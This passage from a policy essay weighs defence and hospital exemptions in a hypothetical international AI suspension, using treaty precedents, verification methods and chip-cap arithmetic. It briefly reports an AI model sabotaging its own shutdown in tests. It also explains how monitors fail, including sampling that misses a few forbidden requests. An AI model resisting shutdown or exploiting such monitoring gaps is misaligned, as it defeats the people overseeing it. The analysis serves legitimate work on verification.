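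Biopreparat's civilian label was useful cover because much of its civilian work was real. Fermenters that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and the same staff can do both jobs. An exempt data centre that really ran missile warning during the day would provide similar cover for forbidden training at night.

Alibek has written that he and his colleagues also believed the United States had never really ended its own weapons programme, which President Nixon had renounced in 1969. In December 1991 he joined a Soviet team that visited American sites. He recalled that he saw no sign of a weapons programme there, but that his superiors still wanted a report that found one. Such a report would have justified their own work. One visit could not have settled the matter, because the United States could have moved a programme elsewhere.

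The United States, Britain and Russia agreed on a system of mutual visits in 1992. It broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories to visitors. In the 2020s the US State Department still assessed that Russia had an offensive programme.

Later disputes concerned American projects that were probably defensive. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from parts sold on the open market to see whether terrorists could do the same. It had tested the factory with harmless bacteria. The Pentagon also planned to make a strain of anthrax that might resist the existing vaccine, because Russian scientists had reported creating such a strain.

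Officials argued that the United States could not defend itself against threats it did not understand. Critics replied that the convention separately bans equipment designed to deliver germs in war, and that this ban has no exception for defence. The US government had not mentioned the projects in the voluntary declarations that parties exchange each year. If a similar bomblet had turned up in a Russian laboratory, the US government would probably not have accepted the officials' argument from Russia without an inspection.

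Two months before those reports, the United States had rejected a draft protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the convention. It argued that the visits would not catch cheats and could expose biodefence and commercial secrets. The first objection was reasonable, since a weapons programme can fit in a small building that its operator can clean before inspectors arrive. But the rejection left other states with no better way to judge the American projects.

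They still had none in 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The US government said it had helped Ukraine with public health and the safe storage of germs. A special meeting of the parties ended without agreement. In November, Russia proposed an investigation in the Security Council, and only China voted with it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Most governments seem to have found the charge unconvincing, but they had to judge it largely on what each side had chosen to publish.

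### Uranium for submarines

The nuclear rules come closest to the exemption that A wants for its missile-warning centre, because they let a state take material out of inspection for a military purpose. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must place all nuclear material they use for peaceful purposes under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors count and seal the material to make sure that nobody diverts it to a bomb. The treaty bans nuclear explosives but does not ban submarine reactors.

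Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement deals with this gap. A state that wants to use material in a permitted military activity must inform the agency, promise not to make weapons with the material, and confirm that the activity breaks no earlier promise to use the material only for peaceful purposes. The state and the agency then agree on when inspections stop, and the state keeps the agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition. Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

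The agency has to agree only to the arrangement's timing, procedures and reporting. Paragraph 14 rules out "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The agency therefore cannot ask whether the country needs a submarine or whether a conventional one would do. It also has no fixed uranium limit to enforce.

That amount could be large. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. Outside analysts estimate that the core of a modern American submarine holds several hundred kilograms, and the fuel stays there for about thirty years. A state that secretly diverted one core could have material for many bombs, although it would first have to remove the fuel from the reactor and process it chemically.

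No state has yet used the provision. Canada considered nuclear submarines in the late 1980s and dropped the plan. Australia and Brazil are likely to be the first, and both were still negotiating their arrangements with the agency in late 2025.

Australia plans to buy American submarines in the early 2030s and later build a new type with Britain. Both types use highly enriched uranium. The reactors are to arrive as complete, welded units that Australia will not open or refuel, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. This helps the inspectors, who could check that a unit went into a submarine and came out decades later still sealed. China has objected, arguing that two nuclear-armed states would be transferring weapons-grade material to a state without nuclear weapons, and that all IAEA members should decide the matter.

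Brazil is building its own submarine and intends to fuel it with low-enriched uranium, which cannot make a bomb without further enrichment. But Brazil enriches the uranium and makes the fuel itself, so more of the process happens inside the country. Its agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and a joint inspection agency provides for "special procedures" for naval propulsion. Negotiators have to settle when these replace the usual inspections. The gap would be much smaller if the usual inspections continued until the fuel entered the submarine than if they stopped at the fuel factory.

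Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it intended to develop naval reactors, and in 2025 the United States backed South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines. The first arrangements will therefore set a precedent for states that the negotiators may trust less. If A and B were drafting an exemption for missile warning, they would likewise have to consider whether they would accept State C relying on the same wording.

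### What went with a shrinking exemption

| Exemption | Who judged a claim | Limit on quantity | What others could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | Outside experts, then all parties | Yes, set each year | Requests, reviews and approved amounts | 16,050 tonnes in 2005, none for 2026 |
| Methyl bromide, quarantine | Each country for itself | None | National totals, with errors | About 8,000 tonnes in 2024 |
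| Research whaling | Each country for itself, until the court ruled in 2014 | Only the country's own targets | Permits and catches | 273 whales in the first season, 1,243 in 2005, then a lower catch and Japan's exit |
| Germ defence | Each country for itself | None in figures | Voluntary declarations | A secret Soviet programme and disputes that nobody could settle |
| Naval reactors | The state on military need, the IAEA on procedure | None fixed | Total quantity and composition | No use so far |

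The only exemption that disappeared was the only one with both an outside review and a yearly cap. The best evidence that these controls matter comes from the two methyl bromide exemptions, which cover the same gas under the same treaty in many of the same countries. The exemption with both controls fell to zero while the other still allowed thousands of tonnes. The American treatment of nursery soil also suggests that a strict exemption loses some of its effect if users can switch to a lenient one, as governments did when they moved from the trade escape clause to antidumping duties.

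But the two exemptions also differ in how easily users can switch. A strawberry grower can adopt any alternative that works and is legal locally, while a log exporter needs one that the importing country accepts, which can take years to agree. After exporters in New Zealand found such alternatives, methyl bromide use fell by 97% in three years without any cap. Growers on Prince Edward Island lacked alternatives, and the outside reviewers approved the same tonnage year after year.

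Substitutes may therefore have mattered more than the review. The review may also have helped to create them, because a government had to show that alternatives were being researched before it could get an exemption, and companies could see a market for those alternatives. Farmers in industrialised countries had known about the 2005 deadline since 1997, whereas a hospital or an army might get a few weeks' notice of an AI suspension.

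Four cases are too few to separate these causes. They are also famous, and a treaty whose exemptions caused no trouble is less likely to have attracted a lawsuit or a scandal. The American pause on risky virus research fits the pattern of bodies judging their own exemptions generously, but it adds only one small example.

The whaling case also shows that disclosure can make a country's claims easier to check. Japan judged its own claims for decades, but it published enough for a court to test them. The Soviet Union also judged its own claims but published almost nothing true, and other governments learned the extent of its programme mainly from defectors. However, disclosure alone did not stop Japan's catch from growing for 18 years. That took a court that could act on the published numbers, and Japan later removed itself from that court's reach.

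Methyl bromide also gave nobody a military advantage. If the United States claimed too large an exemption for its pepper growers, other countries suffered slightly more damage to the ozone layer and perhaps lost some sales, but had no reason to resume fumigating in response. In a mutual suspension, B might resume training if it thought A's exemption was too generous. A would also be much less willing to share details of its missile defences than of its farming with a committee from 15 countries.

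Neither security exemption has ever had a fixed cap or an outside judge of what defence requires. Governments have resisted both constraints, so there is no record of how a defence ministry's claims would change if it had to justify them each year.

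## How exempted systems could be inspected without exposing secrets

A defence ministry might agree to justify its exempt systems to outsiders if it could do so without revealing much else. For example, State B wants proof that the chips at State A's missile-warning centre run only the declared system, while State A wants to hide which missiles that system fails to recognise. Hospitals have to protect patient records, and the companies that built the models want to stop anyone from copying the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model.

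Researchers have proposed several kinds of check, and most designs combine them.

| Method | What A provides | What B learns | What stays hidden | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips | A register of chips and sites | How much computing power A has, and where | What the chips compute | Feasible now for large sites |
| On-site presence | Access for people, cameras and seals | Whether the declared chips are there and switched on | Covered equipment, the contents of the machines | Long established in other fields |
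| Sensors | Readings of power, heat or traffic | Whether the chips are probably training | The data | Laboratory tests |
| Fingerprints | Short codes computed from models and data | Whether sampled work matches A's declaration | Weights, inputs and outputs | Pilots under construction |
| Connection limits | Capped links between chips | Whether large-scale training is practical | The data | A prototype on four chips |
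| Interviews and whistleblowers | Access to staff | What staff say they work on | Whatever staff withhold | Quick to set up, unreliable alone |

### Counting chips and visiting sites

B can check an exemption only if it knows where A's chips are. MIRI's draft treaty bans new training runs above 10^24 operations and requires monitoring of those above 10^22. To enforce these limits, it confines every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips) to declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculated that these chips would need two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a cluster small enough to escape the rule is little use for a large training run.

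Each state would have 120 days to register its larger clusters, including military ones, listing their locations, chip types, serial numbers and connections. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The register would give B the kind of figures the International Court of Justice used to test Japan's whaling permits.

The register's value depends on how well B can find chips that A has left off it. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that finding one with 10,000 is probably feasible. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, estimated that about three factories make the main processors for AI chips, though this was partly a guess.

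Inspectors at a site could compare serial numbers with the register, check the cables and confirm that suspended machines have no power. Machines that are switched off are the easiest to verify, and cameras and seals can guard them between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how a state can admit inspectors and still keep secrets. Any member can request a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a site in another member country. Under the treaty's *managed access* rules, the host may remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether listed substances are present. It may also ask inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose. If it withholds full access, it must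 make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance another way.

These rules suit chemistry because inspectors are looking for a substance, and the host can usually cover its computers without hiding the substance. In a data centre, inspectors need to examine the computers themselves. Covers could still protect much at A's missile-warning centre, such as radar screens and maps, but inspectors would need another way to find out what the chips were computing. The evidence on how well these rules work also comes mostly from exercises, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the chemical treaty's first 25 years.

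MIRI's draft borrows challenge inspections from the chemical treaty but makes them easier to stop. A chemical inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Under MIRI's draft, its own Executive Council has to approve an inspection, and the council's decisions require consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own site.

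A proposal from Uppsala University (2026) would model an AI inspectorate on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, but without its seven-year limit on employment, which drives out experienced staff. According to the proposal, AI inspectors would have to keep revising their methods because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical inspection rules have stayed largely the same since 1997.

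### Sensors and sealed chips

If an exemption lets a party run AI models but not train them, sensors could help show which it is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software can classify the work AI chips are doing when their owner cooperates. But nobody has systematically tested how well this works when the owner disguises the work, and accuracy falls when training is spread across several cloud providers.

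Researchers were working on this gap in late 2026. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip. The accompanying recordings cover training, inference, work unrelated to AI, and training hidden within declared inference. These measurements cover only one chip, far short of a hall containing several thousand. Detailed readings might also reveal secrets, so A would probably want only a verdict to leave the building.

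Another approach is to build the check into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can sign statements about what the chip has done. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secret key needed to sign them. An inspector could then check a claim about the chip's use without seeing the data behind it.

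*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that secure signing on chips would take one to three years to arrive, and that seals, cameras and packaging that reveal tampering would take one to five. The paper rated the latter measures highly feasible, but they do not prevent tampering.

### A fingerprint of the approved model

A *hash* is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash alone. On the day the suspension begins, A could give B the hash of its approved missile-warning model. If A later swapped in a different model, the new model's hash would not match the one B received.

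But a matching file on A's disk does not prove that A's chips are running it. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, proposes to close this gap by recording what goes into and out of the chips. It would work roughly like this:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data on the cluster's cables and calculate hashes of it. B receives the hashes, and A keeps the data.
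2. B later picks some of the hashes at random. A has to bring the matching data to a secure room with no outside connection.
3. Computers in the room rerun the work on the approved model and check whether they get the recorded output. Each side supplies its own computers, because neither would trust the other's chips, and the system compares their results.
4. Only an answer in a format that both sides have agreed, such as "match" or "no match", leaves the room.

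A's confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form, so B cannot store it and decode it years later. The system would work with existing chips. Cankaya wants it to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than a hundredth, and to take weeks or months to install. These are goals for a draft design that nobody has built in full.

Parts of such an inspection system were being built in 2026. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway that hashes everything entering and leaving a data centre and blocks hidden signals in the timing of the traffic. They expected a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The engineering firm Amodo was building a pilot with network taps and rerun computations on a rack of H200 chips,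 according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The startup Lucid Computing was running a test site where a government-funded team tried to defeat the checks. The team controlled the test plan and published its results, including failures.

Rerunning all of A's work would take about as much computing power as doing it the first time. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes rerunning only selected pieces of a training or inference job in a protected environment, while allowing for the small rounding differences that occur even when the job is run honestly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses the fact that models with sufficiently different outputs also differ in their internal activity. Its method can detect a substitute that behaves very differently from the approved model, but may miss a small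 change.

A would also have to submit a new fingerprint whenever it retrained its missile-warning system. B would learn the date of each update and might guess that A had just discovered a new missile.

### Slower links between chips

Large-scale training usually requires many copies of a model to exchange updates after every step, but copies that only answer requests do not need to exchange data. If the parties capped the connections between groups of chips, each group could keep running its model, but the groups could not efficiently train a new one together.

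In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured the traffic between two machines with two chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while answering text requests averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. They proposed a limit of 1 megabyte a second. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded the limit, so the rules would need an exception for that.

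In another test, a training method designed to communicate rarely cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts were still at least 150 times the limit. This result is encouraging, though the test covered only a basic version of one such method, and better ones may appear.

This check places little burden on A and reveals very little, since B sees only how much data moves. But in the prototype, A's own machines would produce the readings, so A could falsify them. A treaty would need hardware that B could inspect. The limits may also fail against training methods that consist mostly of inference, and they do not stop small training runs within one group of chips.

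### Interviews and whistleblowers

Interviews and audits may reveal things that instruments do not detect. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, and the researcher's own government could observe. The two countries could also place auditors in organisations whose work was hard to distinguish from forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimated that the leading AI companies employed about 5,000 technical staff, so interviewing many of them would be feasible.

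An observer from A could steer the conversation away from military plans, but few scientists would report a violation in front of that observer. MIRI's draft therefore adds protected channels for whistleblowers, and its commentary suggests asylum and financial rewards. Advisers to the UN (2025) also listed whistleblower protection among the ways to verify AI, because it lets employees confirm or contradict their employers' claims.

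Staff at an exempt military site might be committing a crime if they told a foreign inspector anything. A would have to change its secrecy laws so that they could legally report a breach of the suspension to an agreed body. Even then, B might not learn of a breach in time. The first senior scientist to reveal the Soviet germ weapons programme defected in 1989, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

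### When permitted and forbidden work are both inference

Many of these checks are designed for a halt to training and are less useful for a suspension of deployed systems. Suppose A may use a general-purpose model only for missile warning. If A also asks the model to plan a cyberattack, the chips and the fingerprint stay the same, the power use may hardly change, and the links stay under the limit. Only the requests and answers differ, and those are what A most wants to hide. Cankaya calls the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect.

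The 16-chip rule has a similar gap. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to run DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, if each parameter takes up one byte. They could not serve many users, but a small intelligence team might not need more. To stop powerful models from running, the parties would have to set a much lower limit, and small clusters are the hardest to find.

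A suspension would make inspection easier in some ways. Most frontier systems would be off, so inspectors would need the difficult checks only at exempt sites. If the exempt model can only read radar signals, inspectors could also largely tell from its fingerprint what A is using it for. Use is hardest to verify for general models, which can do both permitted and forbidden work.

To check how A uses a general model, a program in the secure room could read a random sample of A's requests and report only whether each one fits the declared purpose. Both sides would inspect the program's code beforehand. Lawfare describes how the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic demonstrated this kind of mutual inspection. Programmers can write the program to keep only the result, whereas a human inspector cannot choose to forget what is on a screen.

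Sampling works best against violations that leave many records, such as a secret training run. If the program checks one request in 1,000 and recognises every forbidden one, its chance of catching at least one of *n* forbidden requests is 1 − 0.999^n. That is 99% for 5,000 requests and 63% for 1,000, but only 1% for ten, so ten requests for help with a cyberattack would probably go unnoticed. B could check every request, but this would take more work, and any flaw in the room's security could then expose more of A's secrets.

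The program would also make mistakes. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of jobs a day, so an error rate of one in a million would produce false alarms daily. A mismatched hash could result from cheating, a random hardware fault or a bug. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each revealing more than the last, to follow until they establish the cause. A would have the most reason to refuse those steps at its most secret sites.

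### The Oxford Martin study

The broadest assessment of these methods is *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study from the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative by Harack, Trager and colleagues. They concluded that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort, and possibly sooner. They rated verification for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" in 2025 and expected it to still be "limited" five years later. They also found that research and policy work done now would make future agreements cheaper and safer to verify.

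Harack and colleagues deliberately chose a hard case, in which armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work and a treaty might have to regulate even that. Their solution resembles Cankaya's secure room on a larger scale. The parties would jointly build and guard a neutral data centre, where each could submit secret data for checks without the other seeing it.

The data could come with hashes from network hardware or from *confidential computing*, a feature of some existing chips that keeps data hidden while proving which program processed it. Harack and colleagues thought engineers might design and install equipment outside the AI chips in as little as several months. New features built into the chips would take several years to reach enough of the world's supply. B would also struggle to prove that a finished chip contained no hidden functions, because examining the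 chip's full structure would destroy it.

The study's distinction between data centres and weapons matters for A because its missile defence uses AI in both. The missile-warning model runs in a building, where inspectors can check cables and fit seals. The software that guides an interceptor missile runs on a small mobile device, and inspecting it closely could show B how to defeat the interceptor. An exemption for "missile defence" would cover both systems, but B might eventually be able to verify only the first.

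Nobody yet knew whether confidential computing could withstand the best state hackers, how much network hashing would cost at scale, or how to secure a neutral data centre against every party that used it. Harack and colleagues also wanted research on data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could check before the armed forces moved them to secret locations. That might suit A's generals, but B would have to trust the monitoring equipment inside a container without knowing where it was.

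By late 2026 the field had prototypes but no complete system. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available methods varied in maturity and needed further research and testing. David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who does not claim to be an expert, judged in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training would for now probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. That judgement fits the state of the prototypes. If A and B suspended their systems tomorrow, they would have to switch off exempt sites too, or leave them running with little more than chip counts and cameras to monitor them.

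### If an intelligence agency refuses

All these methods require A to let B's people or equipment into places that A keeps secret. Intelligence agencies may refuse. The Georgetown Security Studies Review notes that states have been wary of admitting outsiders to biodefence laboratories, partly because inspectors might see proprietary technology.

Caution would be reasonable because B's network taps sit on the cables that carry A's secrets. Cankaya assumes that B will try to use the taps for spying, so the design gives A a copy of everything they send out. A can then recalculate the hashes and notice any extra information. Even so, an agency would have to accept the risk that B had a method of attack its own experts had overlooked.

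Armed forces have accepted foreign inspectors at very sensitive sites. Under the START treaties on nuclear arms, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases and counted warheads that their hosts had hidden under covers. Those inspectors needed only a count, but inspectors at an exempt AI site would also want to know what the computers are doing, which is harder to show without revealing secrets.

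A could reduce the risk by moving the exempt system to its own building. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment for this reason. If the missile-warning model ran in a separate building, inspectors could examine the chips without going near the radar or the command centre. Moving the chips would not hide the radar data the model receives, so A would still need the secure room.

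MIRI's draft allows lighter checks at military sites. This might win over some generals, but the sites B has the most reason to fear would get the least physical inspection. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different rules for different sites could weaken the agreement if parties thought the rules unfair.

Making inspection a condition of the exemption would put the most pressure on an agency to allow it. MIRI's draft requires chips to stay off if available methods cannot show that nobody is using them for forbidden work. Under that rule, an agency could keep its site closed to B but would lose the use of its chips. A's government might then overrule the agency, or decide it would rather have no agreement. The agency would have a stronger case for secrecy if the system it wanted to keep were too weak to worry B.

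## Ways to narrow exemptions and what each one costs

Negotiators could avoid most of these problems by granting no exemptions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who co-founded MIRI, demanded this in a 2023 *TIME* article, which the forum post *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* quotes. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs and the closure of all large clusters of AI chips, with "no exceptions, including for governments or militaries."

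### No exceptions, and the replies

Yudkowsky argued that superhuman AI "can have no true owner". If nobody can control such a system, it will kill people in the United States and China whether an army or a company trained it. He said he might exempt AI trained only on biology problems, without internet text and not to the point of talking or planning, but he would drop even that exemption if it complicated the talks.

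The argument is strong if the danger is loss of control, and the rule would make cheating easier to spot, because any large cluster still running would break it. But the argument covers only systems that could escape human control, and a model that can only read radar signals is not one of them. The rule also draws its own line, based on cluster size. Yudkowsky would close large clusters, so scan-reading software on a single hospital computer could presumably stay on, while A's 10-megawatt missile-warning centre would have to close. Enforcement could also be very dangerous, since he wanted states to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre and to run some risk of nuclear war.

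Critics often reply that no major power would sign. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that cyberattacks are already so common that "no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools" in the hope that others would punish an attacker. Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, doubts that Washington would accept a freeze without confirmation that Beijing was complying, or that Beijing would pause while American companies were ahead.

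Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to sign a treaty and then cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China did. They consider verification "almost impossible" against such an adversary, partly because the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They would rather deny China advanced chips and move as fast as possible.

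These replies have opposite implications for exemptions. If states refuse to sign because they need AI for defence, a defence exemption might bring them in. If they plan to sign and cheat, they could use the same exemption to do it. Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, but they acknowledge that the other parties knew about the violations and lacked the will to act. The Soviet germ programme is better evidence for their fear of secret cheating. Their alternative also doesn't address the risk that an American system escapes its operators, although they describe OpenAI's o3 model sabotaging its own shutdown in tests.

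### An older or narrower model

An exemption can protect a service without protecting the model that provides it. For example, A's hospitals could keep reading scans with last year's model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require officials to consider graduated responses to a dangerous AI system, including moving an operation "to a backup system or an earlier version." They would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

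A ceiling on capability counters agencies' tendency to keep their best systems. The parties can test each existing model and list the versions that may run. They cannot test a model before somebody trains it, and Scher and colleagues note that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Draft agreements therefore tend to limit the computation used in training. Among the proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, the strictest bans training above 10^24 operations and the two loosest ban it above 10^27, a thousand times as much.

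Such a limit weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. If that continued, after three years a training run at the 10^24 limit could match one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 operations today. Miotti's draft therefore has the parties review its limit at least once a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that a training limit works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and the models below the limit stay harmless. If developers learn to train a dangerous model across many small sites, each within the rules, the first condition fails.

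Listing an old model by name avoids much of this problem because its weights don't change, although users may get more out of it with better prompts and tools. The restriction mainly hurts uses that face an opponent. A two-year-old model can still read a scan as well as it ever did, but it may not be able to stop an attacker who has a newer one. For cyber defence, the parties could set the ceiling at the best model that anyone can already download. B would then have little new to fear, but A's defenders would have no advantage over their attackers.

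Scher and colleagues also warn that halting training would not be enough if an existing model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or could do much of the work of AI research. The parties would also have to control inference, which requires more invasive checks.

### A cap on exempt chips

The parties could instead limit how many chips the exempt projects may run. This addresses the danger that idle commercial chips will move into defence work. It also limits how much A can do with an exempt model and how quickly A can train another, though it does not make the model less capable.

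An H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed. In a day, 10,000 chips then perform

10,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10^23 operations.

They pass 10^24 operations in about three days and 10^26 in about 290.

| Exempt chips | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
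|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Less precise arithmetic can cut these times by up to half, so a cautious negotiator would set the cap lower than the table suggests.

A cap on how fast a model can run can still allow a large training run. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives the example of a cap of 10^20 operations a second, the full speed of about 100,000 H100s. At 40% use, a cluster that size could also train a new model with 10^26 operations in a month. Aguirre therefore adds a separate limit on training. Any closely linked cluster above 10^18 operations a second, or about 1,000 H100s, would also need regular permission from a remote controller to keep computing.

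The cap also does nothing about chips that B doesn't know exist. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that outsiders can detect most sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. A program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks much like a hospital's. B would gain little from holding A to 1,000 exempt chips if A could hide another 5,000.

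### Breakout time

*Breakout time* is how long a party would need to turn permitted capacity into a forbidden capability. In nuclear diplomacy it usually means the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers let Iran keep enriching uranium for civilian use, but limited it to about a third of its centrifuges and a stockpile of 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. US officials estimated that these limits lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

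Iran could still have made the material for a bomb if it had been determined to. The nuclear deal's limits were meant to give inspectors time to notice an attempt and other governments time to respond. They worked only while the parties kept to the deal. The United States left it in 2018, Iran began exceeding the limits the next year, and the time Iran would have needed to make enough material for a bomb eventually fell to weeks.

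Suppose B needs 30 days to detect forbidden training at A's exempt site, 60 to rule out a false alarm and 90 to restart its own programme, or 180 days in total. If 10^26 operations would give A a dangerous model, a cap of 10,000 chips would leave B about 110 days to spare. At 20,000 chips, A would finish after 146 days, more than a month before B was ready. If 10^24 operations were enough, the cap would have to be about 160 chips for B to be ready in time.

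Faster detection would allow a higher cap. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calculates how many chips inspectors would have to sample to have a 90% chance of catching a large training run within 30 days of its end. To catch a run before it finished, inspectors could look for runs that had reached only a fraction of the limit.

B's 180 days may not stay sufficient. In Gan's model, a cheating follower's catch-up time shrinks as both sides add chips. Detecting the cheating after ten months would be soon enough at the start of the pause, but a year later the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up. A fixed cap in H100-equivalents would slow this decline but not stop it, because exempt AI systems may help researchers find better training methods.

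Gan also separates deterring a breakout from preventing one. With just enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable, an attempt would still succeed about 68% of the time. By his formula, cutting that success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would be willing to pay for.

Chips that A has switched off also affect breakout time, because A could switch them back on. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that if an agreement collapsed, the parties could immediately redirect this spare capacity to the work they had promised not to do. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if states dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, but they chose not to propose this because people would also lose safe uses of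 existing AI.

### Expiry dates and substitutes

An expiry date that nobody can extend prevents a unit from renewing its exemption by staying dependent on AI. In the earlier example, A's unit had reason to build a $10 million backup only if it saw more than a 30% chance that the waiver body would refuse its next application. With a fixed expiry date, the unit is certain to lose the exemption. Building the backup then costs it $15 million in the first year, including the $5 million advantage it gives up, while doing nothing costs $50 million.

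The unit may not believe the date will be enforced, especially if lives depend on the system. The Pentagon postponed its deadline for removing Claude. A gradual reduction would be more believable. The exemption could lose a quarter of its chips every six months unless A showed that it had paid for a substitute, tested it and found that it did not work.

This would make A pay for two systems at once and keep staff in practice with the older one. Large defence ministries can afford that more easily than small hospitals, which might need help from a common fund. Some uses may never have a good substitute. Scher and colleagues want their halt to last for decades if necessary, so an exemption that expired every year might come up for renewal dozens of times, and the parties could quarrel over it each time.

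An expiry date does not restrict what A does in the meantime. With 10,000 chips, A could pass 10^24 operations more than a hundred times before its first renewal.

### Equal allowances

If two rival countries may each run the same number of exempt chips, neither has to justify its defence policy to the other, and neither gains by exaggerating its needs. This could keep one side's request for an exemption from prompting a larger one from the other.

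However, allowing both sides equal numbers of chips favours the side that is behind in chips. With as much computing power as the leader, Gan's follower would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Equal numbers may also encourage waste. If A needs 1,000 chips and B needs 10,000, both would be allowed 10,000, and A would probably use the 9,000 it doesn't need.

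Negotiators could aim for equal breakout times instead, which would give the side with better models fewer chips. This fits the purpose of the agreement better, but each side would have to tell the other how advanced its models were. The side with better models would also have to explain at home why its rival was allowed more chips.

### A joint panel

A panel with members from both sides would prevent a ministry from judging its own claims, as outside review did for methyl bromide. But the panel could split evenly. If a tie ended the exemption, B's members could shut down A's missile warning during a crisis, and if a tie extended it, A would need only the votes of its own members. A compromise would let the exemption continue for 90 days at its existing size and on its existing model while neutral experts decided.

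Larger plans for an AI slowdown have the same gap. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, proposes a slowdown that the United States and China would verify. Rodriguez and Cox explain that instead of a single global regulator, each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could check what the others were doing. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how governments would see all computing but has no actual procedures for making decisions. A's exemption could run into this problem in the first week, if both sides agreed on what the chips were doing but not on whether it should continue.

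A panel could also receive too many applications to review properly. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants an international agency to approve new training runs above a certain size and gives a billion parameters as an example. That is tiny by current standards, so a panel using that threshold might have little time for the few applications that mattered. PauseAI's proposal would reduce the load by excluding narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

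### A price for each use

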